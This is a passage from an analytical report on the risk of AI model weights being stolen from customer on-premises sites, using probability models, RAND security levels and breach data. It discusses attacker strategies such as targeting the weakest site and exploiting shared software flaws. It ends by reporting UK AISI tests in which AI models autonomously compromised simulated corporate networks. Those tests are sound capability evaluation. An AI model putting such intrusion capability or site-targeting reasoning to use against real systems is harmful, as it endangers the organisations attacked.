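A lower insider share does not show that a factory's employees are more trustworthy than a hospital's. Verizon warns that differences between industries can come from reporting rules and sample sizes. The insider share also depends on how often outsiders attack. Suppose insiders cause 12 of an industry's 100 breaches in a year and outsiders cause the other 88. If outside breaches double to 176 and insider breaches stay at 12, the insider share falls from 12 percent to about 6 percent, although employees are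 no less dangerous.

More fundamentally, these percentages describe breaches that have already happened, whereas site risk is the chance that a theft happens at all. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against confusing the two. If 1,000 organizations suffer 25 breaches in a year and insiders are involved in 12 percent of them, there are three insider breaches, or a yearly chance of 0.3 percent per organization. With 250 breaches and the same insider share, there would be 30 insider breaches and the chance would be 3 percent. Calculating the risk therefore requires knowing how many organizations had no breach, and Verizon does not collect data on those. It also requires knowing how many breaches would have reached the weights, since a thief who takes a bank's customer list may never reach its AI servers.

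Verizon's sample has gaps as well. Martin-Vegue points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, the case met Verizon's criteria and a contributor could supply the details. The report's margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, accounts for chance in the sample but not for thefts that nobody noticed. Verizon also attributes part of the recent fall in misuse, from nearly 8 percent of breaches two years earlier, to changes in who contributes data.

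According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM's annual study put the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. Because this average covers only organizations that suffered a breach, it doesn't measure how likely a breach is. It is also a poor guide to the loss of a model that may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

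### How much a clean record can prove

A direct estimate of site risk is the number of thefts divided by the number of site-years, where one site-year is one site holding the weights for one year. There is no public count of the sites that have held closed models, so nobody outside the developers can calculate this rate.

A single leak like Mistral's would be weak evidence about the rate of theft, even if the number of customers holding the model were known. Suppose, for illustration, that ten customers had each held the model for four months, or 3.3 site-years in all. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly risk at each site would run from less than 1 percent to about 81 percent. This range is probably too high, because the case became public only through the leak. If another developer had given an old model to ten customers and nothing had happened, journalists would have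 had no reason to write about it.

A developer may instead have a record with no thefts at all and take it as proof that its sites are safe. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a record can prove. If each site has the same yearly risk p, and what happens in one site-year does not affect the others, then the chance of getting through n site-years without a theft is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that is still compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

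(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

For 100 site-years, the limit is therefore about 3 percent a year. At that risk, the chance of no thefts in 100 site-years is 0.97^100, or 4.8 percent. The limit is not an estimate of the true risk, which could be close to zero, and it does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the risk is lower. The record is too short to distinguish a very safe fleet from one in which each site has a 2.5 percent chance of having the weights stolen every year.

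| Site-years without a theft | Highest yearly site risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer with ten sites would need ten years to collect 100 site-years, by which time it would have replaced the model many times. To show that the yearly risk is below 0.1 percent, it would need 300 sites for ten years, so it would have to accept most of the risk before it had the evidence to justify doing so.

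These limits also assume that the developer would discover every theft. If it discovers only half of them, a record of 100 site-years without a known theft is compatible with a yearly risk of about 6 percent, and if it discovers only one in ten, with a risk of about 30 percent. These fractions are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of weight thefts is discovered. The Mistral and LLaMA leaks were easy to discover because somebody posted the files online for anyone to download, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do.

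Shared suppliers weaken the evidence further. If one integrator administers ten sites for ten years, the developer has 100 site-years of experience but has observed only one integrator for ten years. For a theft through that integrator, the table's line for 10 applies, with a limit of 26 percent a year. New sites may also differ from the old ones. If the developer's first customers were banks with large security departments, their clean record is weak evidence about a small law firm that installs the model later.

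## How fast does the chance of at least one theft grow with the number of sites?

Nobody has measured the yearly risk of theft at a site, but an assumed value is enough to calculate the risk for the whole fleet. Aggregate risk is the probability that somebody steals the weights from at least one place in a given period, including the developer's own systems. If each customer site has a 1 percent risk per year, the chance of at least one theft is a little under 10 percent across ten customer sites and about 63 percent across a hundred. These figures assume that the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one doesn't change the chance of a theft at another.

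### One theft is enough

The simplest way to find the aggregate risk is to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Let p0 be the yearly risk of theft from the developer's own systems, p1 the site risk at the first customer site, and so on up to pN at the last of N sites. The first site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p1. The model stays secret only if every place gets through safely, and for independent places the chance of that is the product of the separate chances. The aggregate risk is what remains:

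P = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pN)

Extra copies protect data against loss but make it harder to keep secret. A bank with three backups of its accounts loses the data only if all three fail. But if a developer has copies of its weights at three customers' sites, a leak at any one of them exposes the weights, however good the security is at the other two.

The higher the developer's own risk, p0, the less the customer sites add to the total. If p0 is 2 percent, ten sites at 1 percent each raise the aggregate risk to 11.4 percent, an increase of 9.4 percentage points. If p0 is 20 percent, the same ten sites raise it to 27.6 percent, an increase of 7.6 points, because the developer more often loses the weights in the same year as a customer. The remaining calculations leave out p0 to show the effect of the sites alone.

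### Equal sites

If all N sites have the same site risk p, the formula simplifies to P = 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the yearly risk stays the same over several years, the exponent becomes the number of site-years. The table assumes an illustrative site risk of 1 percent.

| Sites | Sum of the site risks | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in three years | Added to the one-year risk by one more site |
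|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.99 points |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 0.90 points |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 77.9% | 0.61 points |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 0.37 points |

Adding up the site risks is nearly accurate when there are few sites. At 1 percent per site per year, the sum for ten sites is 10 percent, and the exact figure is 9.6 percent. The sum is too high because it counts a year with two thefts twice. Such years are rare with ten sites, but at 50 they are common enough to matter. At 100 sites the sum reaches 100 percent, although the chance of a year without a theft is still better than one in three.

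The aggregate risk therefore depends roughly on the number of sites multiplied by the site risk. A hundred sites at 0.1 percent have an aggregate risk of 9.5 percent, nearly the same as ten sites at 1 percent. A developer that wants ten times as many customers without raising the aggregate risk has to cut the site risk to about a tenth.

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) uses a related approximation for computers in a company's network. When incidents are rare and independent, the number of affected machines approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, λ. The chance of at least one incident is about 1 − e^(−λ). For 50 sites that each have a 1 percent chance of theft, λ is 0.5 and the formula gives 39.3 percent, while the exact figure is 39.5 percent. The approximation also works when the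 sites have different risks, as long as each risk is small.

Security incidents that are rare on any one machine become routine across many. Peters and Eian, who work for the Norwegian security company Mnemonic, studied 110,924 machines at 23 organizations over 12 weeks. In an average week, only 0.134 percent of the machines appeared in a security incident, but over the whole period there were nearly 1,300 cases. Most such incidents would never reach a model's weights, so the percentage can't be used to estimate the risk of theft at a site.

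Every added site raises the expected number of thefts by 0.01 a year, however small its figure in the last column of the table. The hundred-and-first site adds only 0.37 percentage points to the chance of at least one theft because a theft is already likely without it. Additional thefts matter if the first thief keeps the weights secret, because a second thief may be more dangerous or may publish them. With 100 sites at 1 percent, the chance of two or more thefts in a year is about 26 percent.

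### Limits that hold without independence

Thefts at sites that run the same software or attract the same attacker are not independent. However the sites are connected, the chance of at least one theft cannot be lower than the chance at the riskiest site, because one theft there is enough. It also cannot be higher than the sum of the chances at all the sites, capped at 100 percent. For 50 sites that each have a 1 percent chance of theft, these limits are 1 percent and 50 percent.

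The chance of at least one theft in a year is at its lower limit if the weights are always stolen from all 50 sites in the same year. Every site would then be safe in 99 years out of 100, and all 50 would lose the weights in the remaining year. The chance is at its upper limit if no two sites ever lose the weights in the same year, because the same 50 thefts per century would then fall in 50 different years.

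Most real connections between sites make the chance of at least one theft lower than it would be if the sites were independent. Suppose a developer learns that 49 of its 50 sites got through the year safely. If they all run the same software, this is evidence that nobody broke the software that year, so the fiftieth site is more likely to be safe too. The chance that all 50 are safe is therefore higher than the formula for independent sites gives.

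*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a study of how insurers can spread the risk of cloud outages, cites earlier research in which cyber incidents at different firms were either positively correlated or uncorrelated. It describes negative correlation as rare and hard to justify. Theft of model weights could be an exception, because a thief needs only one copy and may stop after getting it. If all the risk came from one such thief, thefts at two sites would seldom coincide, and the chance of at least one theft would be closer to the sum of the chances at each site.

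Peters and Eian consider independence between machines unlikely, and their weekly figures support them. The share of machines in an incident ranged from 0.06 to 0.27 percent per week. If the risk were constant and the machines independent, the share would stay between about 0.11 and 0.16 percent in most weeks, given the roughly 80,000 machines observed in an average week. So either incidents hit several machines together or the risk changed from week to week. Both would also make the sites in a fleet dependent on one another.

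### Common-cause failure

Engineers who assess nuclear plants study this kind of dependence under the name of common-cause failure. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in reactors, attributes such failures to a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. Its examples of coupling factors include shared design, hardware, installation, maintenance and procedures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components for analysis if they are alike in ways such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Customer sites that run a model on the same type of server, under the same integrator, would fall into such a group. The flaw or the stolen password is the cause, and the shared product or administrator is the coupling factor.

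The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the effect. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failure probability to causes that disable the whole group, and the rest to causes that affect that component alone. For 50 sites with an illustrative site risk of 1 percent, it gives these results.

| Share of each site's risk that comes from a common cause (β) | At least one theft in a year |
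|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% |
| 10% | 36.4% |
| 30% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

These results may surprise a nuclear engineer, because common causes usually make a reactor less safe. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* examines a design in which four divisions of equipment monitor the reactor, and at least two must signal before it shuts down. The shutdown therefore fails only if three or more divisions fail. If each division had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the shutdown would fail about four times in a million. If a tenth of that 1 percent came from a cause that disabled all four, the shutdown would fail about once in a thousand, or 250 times as often. Common causes are dangerous in the reactor because they disable the backups, but a fleet of sites has no backups to disable, because a single theft is enough for the model to be stolen.

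The same study uses a version of the model in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own β. This version suits a fleet better. Suppose 20 percent of each site's risk comes from software that all 50 sites share, 10 percent from its integrator, and 70 percent from the site itself. If five integrators serve ten sites each, the chance of at least one theft is about 30 percent.

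The right value of β for thefts is unknown. For reactor hardware, the study calculates β by scoring a system on eight attributes, with weights that reliability engineers chose. The result ranges from 0.001 for the best possible scores to 0.3 for the worst. These values may be too low for thefts, because hardware faults are not deliberate, while an attacker may well look for a flaw that works at many sites. RAND notes that states and other large organizations invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software and then use them in several operations.

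### One flaw at 50 sites

The beta-factor table holds each site's total risk at 1 percent and varies only its source. In practice, a flaw in shared software can add to the risk at every site, so the table's lower figures should not reassure a developer.

Suppose that each site has a 1 percent yearly risk of theft from its own weaknesses, such as a dishonest technician. All the sites also run the same management software. Each year, there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker finds a serious flaw in this software and uses it to attack every site before the customers have patched it. If that happens, the attacker has a 20 percent chance of reaching the weights at each site, independently of the other sites. All these numbers are illustrative.

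For a single site, the flaw adds 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percentage point, so the site risk almost exactly doubles. For the fleet, years with and without the flaw have to be calculated separately. In a year without it, 50 sites have a 60.5 percent chance of no theft. In a year with it, the chance that all 50 also withstand the attacks is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. The fleet's overall chance of no theft is therefore about 95 percent of 60.5 percent, or 57.5 percent, which makes the aggregate risk 42.5 percent.

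| Sites | Without the flaw | With the flaw | Wrong answer from treating the doubled site risks as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 42.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 86.6% |

The flaw raises the aggregate risk at 50 sites by three points, whereas a developer that ignored the dependence would expect a rise of 24 points. The rise is this small only because the sites are already so risky on their own. If better guards and vetting cut each site's own risk to 0.1 percent, the aggregate risk would be 4.9 percent without the flaw and 9.6 percent with it. With the flaw present, further improvements at individual sites could never bring the aggregate risk below 5 percent. Once each site's own risk is low enough, the developer therefore gains more from securing the shared software than from securing the buildings.

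The number of sites matters less for this part of the risk. Once an attacker has the flaw, the chance of at least one theft is already 89 percent with ten sites, so adding 40 more can raise it by at most 11 points.

Serious flaws in shared software are common. According to RAND, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Most of them would not have let an attacker reach a model's weights, but a customer's server runs many other programs too.

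One flaw can expose many organizations. Help Net Security's *Attacker compromised nearly 1000 Zyxel switches since August (CVE-2026-7273)* (2026) reports that a single attacker took data from 996 network switches in 48 countries, about two months after the manufacturer had released a patch. Prompt patching would have stopped that attacker, but it does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the manufacturer can fix it. Markovic's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used a zero-day for months against vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines.

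Attackers seldom breach every site that shares a flaw. ITPro's *Hackers have breached hundreds of Zimbra servers* reports 274 known breaches of an email system, while at least 8,200 organizations were still running vulnerable versions. That is about three breaches per hundred organizations. The ratio is rough, because some organizations had settings that made the flaw harmless, and investigators had probably not found every breach. In the worked example, a success rate of 3 percent instead of 20 would still give the attacker a 78 percent chance of getting the weights from at least one of 50 sites. An attacker who wanted one particular model would probably try harder at each site than criminals who scan the internet for easy victims.

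The number of victims can also grow quickly after a flaw becomes public. Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026) describes how a few stealthy intrusions through Citrix's NetScaler, which companies use to manage remote access and network traffic, turned into indiscriminate attacks after researchers published working attack code. One researcher was tracking more than 100 victim organizations and estimated that fewer than 10 percent of the exposed machines had the patch. A flaw that a spy first uses against one or two chosen sites may therefore threaten every site in a fleet within days.

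### Attempts and sites

RAND similarly notes that if many attack operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the feasibility score for a single operation. The arithmetic is the same as for sites, but the number of attempts can differ from the number of sites. Twenty independent attempts with a 2 percent chance each have a 33 percent chance of at least one success, whether the attacker makes all of them at one site or one at each of twenty sites.

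A site risk therefore includes an assumption about how often attackers try. If a site faces *a* attempts a year and each succeeds with probability *q*, its risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*a*. If *q* is 2 percent and there are two attempts a year, the risk is just under 4 percent. Doubling the attempts nearly doubles the risk, even if nothing about the site changes.

This leaves an important question about large fleets. If attackers have a fixed capacity for attempts, a new site may only draw some of them away from the old ones, and the site risks fall as the fleet grows. In the extreme case, with equally strong sites and a fixed total of 20 attempts, the aggregate risk stays at 33 percent however many sites there are. If each new site instead brings two attempts of its own, 50 sites face 100 attempts and the aggregate risk is 87 percent. The tables above assume something like the second case, because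 they keep the site risk constant as sites are added. (Attackers can also choose the site where they expect the least resistance, which the next section takes up.)

The second case is more plausible for the most capable attackers. RAND estimates that leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, and notes that much of the cost lies in finding flaws and building tools, which can be reused. A state that has paid for a way into one site may be able to try it at others for little extra money. An individual criminal with a few weeks is closer to the first case. A dishonest employee fits neither case, because he can attack only the site where he works, and each new site has its own employees.

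Repeated attempts at one site are also less independent than attempts at different sites. A failed attempt to deceive the administrators may make them more suspicious or teach the attacker what to say next time. A failed attempt at one site protects other customers only if someone warns them.

### Risks that change and thefts that nobody notices

The three-year column in the table of equal sites is calculated as if attackers were as interested and capable in the third year as in the first. If 50 sites each start with a 1 percent yearly risk and that risk doubles each year, the chance of at least one theft in three years is 97 percent, compared with 78 percent if the risk stays constant. If the risk halves each year because newer models make this one less attractive, the chance is 58 percent. Peters and Eian observe that AI is speeding up attacks, from finding flaws to using them, so the risk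 at a site may rise if its defenses stay the same.

The formula gives the chance that a theft happens, which is higher than the chance that the developer hears of one. Suppose the developer discovers half of all thefts. With 50 sites at 1 percent a year, it would have a 78 percent chance of a year without a known theft, but only a 60.5 percent chance of a year without any theft. After a year with no known theft, there would still be a 22 percent chance that one had gone undiscovered. Searching for intrusions helps but can miss some. Help Net Security reports that Citrix gave its customers a script to look for signs of the NetScaler attacks and acknowledged that it might miss real ones.

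### A tenfold error in the site risk

The largest weakness is the value of p. Peters and Eian write that organizations struggle to estimate how often a particular kind of attack will cause a loss because they have little data about it and find it hard to say how often attackers will reach them and how well their defenses will hold. There is hardly any data on theft of weights from customers' sites, so an estimate of p could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

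| Sites | Site risk 0.1% | Site risk 1% | Site risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

For 50 sites, the chance of at least one theft within a year could be modest, substantial or close to certain, depending on which column is right. A developer willing to accept a yearly risk of 10 percent could have 105 sites, ten or just one. A mistake about p matters far more than adding or removing a few sites, and it may also matter more than the choice between the independent formula and a better one. In the example of the shared flaw, ignoring the dependence changed the answer for 50 sites from 42.5 to 63.4 percent, while raising p from 0.1 to 1 percent here multiplies the risk for 50 sites by eight.

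By the rule of three, 100 site-years without a theft would rule out the risk in the right-hand column but would hardly distinguish between the other two. Such a record is only about two and a half times as likely at an annual risk per site of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, which is weak evidence for choosing between ten sites and a hundred.

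## Does the least secure customer set the security of every copy?

The risk of theft from a fleet is at least as high as the risk at its least secure site, and it can be much higher. Under the weakest-link rule, a fleet is exactly as secure as its least secure site. This is correct if the attacker knows which site is easiest to steal from and can make only one attempt. An attacker who can try many sites has a better chance of success than the rule implies.

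The rule assumes that all the copies are identical, that stealing one is enough, and that the attacker can find and reach the weakest site. If these assumptions hold, a developer gains nothing by securing 49 sites and neglecting the fiftieth, because the attacker will target the fiftieth.

### Are the copies identical, and is one enough?

Customers do not all hold the same model. A bank that runs only Haiku, the smallest Claude model on offer, cannot lose the weights of Opus. Each model is therefore only as secure as the least secure site that holds it. For a developer's best model, that site may be quite secure, even if a smaller model runs on a badly managed server elsewhere.

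Smaller differences between copies protect the developer less. A compressed copy can still be useful to a thief, as Mistral's leaked model was. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, since many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. A theft from one site can therefore still compromise the model, even if that site's copy is compressed or incomplete.

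The premise that one theft is enough is the strongest of the three. It also applies within a single site, where different kinds of attack can each reach the weights independently. RAND concludes that spending more on defenses against malicious code doesn't make up for gaps in physical security or for staff who take bribes. A bank with excellent network security can therefore still be the least secure site if an attacker can get in through its cleaning contractor.

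### Can the attacker find and reach the weakest site?

Attackers can learn the names of some customers from the press, since suppliers often announce them. Finding out which customer has the worst security is harder. An internet scan may show that a company has an unpatched remote-access device, but it won't show whether someone left a copy of the weights on a test server or whether the guards check bags. A dishonest employee may know such things, but only about one site.

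A developer can try to keep attackers from learning where its security is weak. At SL4, RAND expects an organization to treat important details of its security system as sensitive and to discuss them only in secure places. At SL3, it suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens the files. An attacker looking for the weakest site might pick the decoy, although many of RAND's experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

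The weakest site also depends on who is attacking. The table gives illustrative chances that one attempt succeeds at each of three imaginary sites.

| Site | Foreign criminal working remotely | Local thief | The site's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a guarded, connected data center | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Law firm with a connected server in its office | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Ministry with a guarded, disconnected network | 1% | 2% | 60% |

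The law firm is the weakest site against both the criminal and the local thief. The largest number in the table is the risk that the ministry's own government decides to take the model. A developer that ranks its sites by how well they resist hackers would put the ministry at the top and might never notice that risk.

The developer's own systems can also be easier to steal from than any customer's. An attacker who can make only one attempt will then target the developer, so adding any number of such customers doesn't change his chance of success. This is a reasonable argument for allowing on-premises deployment at very secure sites, but it fails once the attacker can make a second attempt.

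### An attacker with a limited number of attempts

Suppose an attacker can afford k attempts, makes no more than one at each site, and starts with the weakest. Let q1 be the chance of success at the weakest site, q2 the chance at the next weakest, and so on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the same formula as the aggregate risk:

P = 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qk)

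These are chances per attempt, so they differ from the yearly site risks used earlier.

The table covers five hypothetical sites, where the chances of a successful attempt are 30, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The last column shows the result for an attacker who can't tell the sites apart and picks them at random.

| Attempts (k) | Weakest sites first | Sites picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 12.0% |
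| 2 | 37.0% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 41.1% |
| 5 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The weakest-link rule gives 30 percent in every case. That figure is exact for a single well-informed attempt, far too high for a single uninformed one, and far too low for five attempts. An attacker with five attempts tries every site, so knowing which one is weak doesn't help him. Keeping secret which site is weak therefore protects the fleet only against attackers with few attempts.

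A developer can also use the model to decide where to spend money. Each row of the next table changes one thing about the five sites, and the attacker again starts with the weakest.

| Change to the fleet | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| Improve the weakest site from 30% to 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 34.2% |
| Improve the two strongest sites from 5% to 1% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 44.4% |
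| Add a sixth site at 5% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| Add a sixth site at 40% | 40.0% | 62.2% | 67.7% |

Improving security at the weakest site helps against every attacker, but spending on the strongest sites helps only if the attacker gets as far as trying them. The weakest-link rule is therefore more useful for deciding which sites to improve first than for estimating the risk of theft.

Adding a strong site doesn't raise the risk of theft by an attacker who can make five attempts or fewer, because he has weaker sites to attack. But a developer can't be sure that a new site is strong. If one applicant in 20 has a serious weakness that the developer's checks miss, a fleet of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one such site, and a fleet of 50 has a 92 percent chance. So a larger fleet helps even an attacker who can make only one attempt, as long as he can find the least secure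 site.

The assumption of one attempt per site may be wrong. If a second attempt at the weakest site is as likely to work as the first, the attacker should keep trying there. Three independent attempts at that site, each with a 30 percent chance of success, have a 65.7 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 43.3 percent for one attempt at each of the three weakest sites. But a failed attempt usually lowers the chance of success at the same site, and the attacker should move on when that chance falls below the chance at the next site.

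A failed attempt can also lead to a warning for the other sites. Suppose the developer has a 50 percent chance of discovering each failed attempt and closing the same route everywhere. An attacker who plans to try all five sites then has a 35.6 percent chance of success instead of 48.8 percent. Prompt warnings bring the risk closer to that of the weakest site alone, but they can't bring it lower, because nobody can warn the first site attacked.

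### One weak site among many ordinary ones

Whether to remove a weak customer depends on how much of the fleet's total risk comes from that customer. The calculation uses yearly site risks again and treats the sites as independent. Suppose ordinary sites each have a 0.2 percent yearly risk and one weak site has a 10 percent yearly risk.

| Number of ordinary sites | Aggregate risk without the weak site | With the weak site | With the weak site but half as many ordinary sites |
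|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 49 | 9.3% | 18.4% | 14.2% |
| 500 | 63.2% | 66.9% | 45.4% |

With ten ordinary sites, the weakest-link rule gives a 10 percent chance of theft within a year. The correct figure is 11.8 percent, so the rule is a good approximation. With 49 ordinary sites, the weak site accounts for about half the risk. With 500, the rule is badly wrong, because someone would probably steal the weights from an ordinary site within a year even if the weak site didn't exist.

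Whatever the size of the fleet, the weak site multiplies the chance of a year without theft by 0.9. About 53 ordinary sites have the same effect, since 0.998^53 is also about 0.9. A developer should therefore remove or repair the weak site first, because losing one customer is better than losing 53. Repairing it may be nearly as good as removing it. If repairs cut its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the aggregate risk with 49 ordinary sites falls to 10.3 percent, one point above the figure without the weak site.

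In the fleet of 500, however, removing the weak site leaves a risk of 63 percent, so the developer has to reduce the number of sites or improve all of them. To compare the two problems, the developer can compare the total risk of the ordinary sites with the risk of the weak site. The ordinary sites contribute 0.02 expected thefts a year in the fleet of ten, 0.098 in the fleet of 49 and 1.0 in the fleet of 500, while the weak site contributes 0.1.

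Nobody can measure site risk precisely enough to tell 0.2 percent from 0.4 percent. But a developer may be able to recognize the weak site in this example without calculating its risk, because it is 50 times as risky as the others. An unencrypted copy of the weights on a shared test server would be a strong sign of such a site. If inspections find nothing so obvious, limiting the total number of customers is probably more useful than removing them one by one over small differences in score.

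### What level can a fleet claim on RAND's scale?

Part of the weakest-link rule applies to RAND's scale: a fleet can't be rated higher than its least secure site. If a developer's own data centers meet SL3 and one customer's server room meets only SL1, an attacker who can defeat SL1 can get the model.

But a fleet made up entirely of SL3 sites may still fall short of SL3. RAND's definition doesn't put a number on "likely", but suppose it means a 95 percent chance of stopping one operation. If 20 sites each face one such operation, the chance that all of them stop the attack is 36 percent. At least one site will then probably lose the weights, even though each site is likely to stop the attack it faces.

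Many customers could meet SL2. It sets no fixed limit on the number of copies, as long as each one meets the requirements. The weights must be strongly encrypted and stay on servers rather than laptops, with the keys in a dedicated management system. The organization must record every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit, and an accredited outside firm must review the system and try to break in before it is considered secure. A developer with 50 customers would need such a review at all 50, but an ordinary bank could pass one.

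SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. On-premises deployment adds more insiders than almost anything else. Fifty banks like the imaginary one described earlier would put up to 4,150 people close to the weights, and an SL2 rating would be little help in judging whether one of them could steal a copy.

SL3 covers insiders, and several of its requirements conflict with ordinary licensing. The table compares hardware run by the customer with an enclosure run by a cloud provider in the customer's building. The judgments about each arrangement are inferred from the requirements because RAND does not rate these products.

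| SL3 requirement | Customer-run hardware | Provider-run enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of centrally managed storage locations | Broken: each customer manages its own | Central management is possible, but a large fleet breaks the limit on number |
| No third-party service has access to the weights | Broken if the customer or its integrator can read them | Depends on whether the provider counts as a third party |
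| Several people approve each full copy | Possible for the delivery, unenforceable afterward | Possible if only the provider can make copies |
| No more than 20 people can copy the weights | Broken by two banks like the imaginary one | Possible if one small team serves every site |
| Even authorized users cannot read the weights directly | Broken if the customer's administrators control the host | Possible if the customer gets only the model's answers |
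| The building's owner does not provide the guards | Broken if the customer guards its own building | Broken too, unless someone else guards the enclosure |

RAND does not say how many locations count as a "small number". Its examples are separate copies for training, research and production, so a handful of enclosures might qualify, but 50 probably would not.

The ban on third-party services is also open to interpretation. SL3 lets a developer store weights with a cloud provider on a network dedicated to sensitive data, so RAND can't mean to exclude every outside company. A developer could argue that an enclosure run by its usual cloud provider extends the same arrangement. The argument fails if the customer's staff or the provider's local subcontractors can also access the weights.

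RAND offers three options for preventing users from reading the weights directly. Users may work through an approved interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. They may run their own code in an environment that limits how much data can leave, for example to 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Or they may work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic storage. The approved interface suits a customer who only wants answers from the model, but it offers no protection if the customer's administrators can log in to the underlying machine and copy the files.

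SL3 also forbids machines that hold the weights from sharing space with less secure applications or with other organizations. An AWS AI Factory shared by a group of public authorities could break this rule, because the authorities might have separate accounts on the same hardware, as is normal in a cloud.

The limit of 20 people is an expert judgment rather than a measured threshold, and the experts disagreed about it. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Exceeding the limit slightly therefore does not prove that a developer's weights are insecure, but customer-run deployment exceeds it so easily that the disagreement makes little difference.

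Even SL4 allows several protected installations that each hold a copy of the weights, but it bars third parties from ever having access to the weights or the installation around them. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its isolation requirements but that a more specialized service might. At a minimum, the developer's hardware would need a separate room. In a customer's building, this suggests a locked room that the customer pays for but its own employees cannot enter.

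RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design for purpose-built facilities meant to reach SL5, which RAND in 2024 considered not yet achievable. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. It may eventually suit a few government sites built from scratch, but it differs greatly from a rack in a bank's existing machine room.

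### Does automation let attackers try more sites?

How many sites an attacker can try depends partly on how much effort each attempt takes. If skilled people have to do all the work, a small team can try only a few. AI models that break into networks on their own could raise that number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested this ability on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges.

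One of these ranges, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. At that rate, one person working full-time would need roughly half a year to attack 50 similar networks by hand. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

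These networks were easy targets because they were small, the model started with access to them, and there were no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI also did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. A 30 percent success rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a bank with active defenders, but it could be enough for an attacker who can repeat the attempt. Ten independent attempts at 30 percent have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

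AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, administrative and research departments have separate systems for managing accounts. Its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no password for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines.

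On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run, and that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

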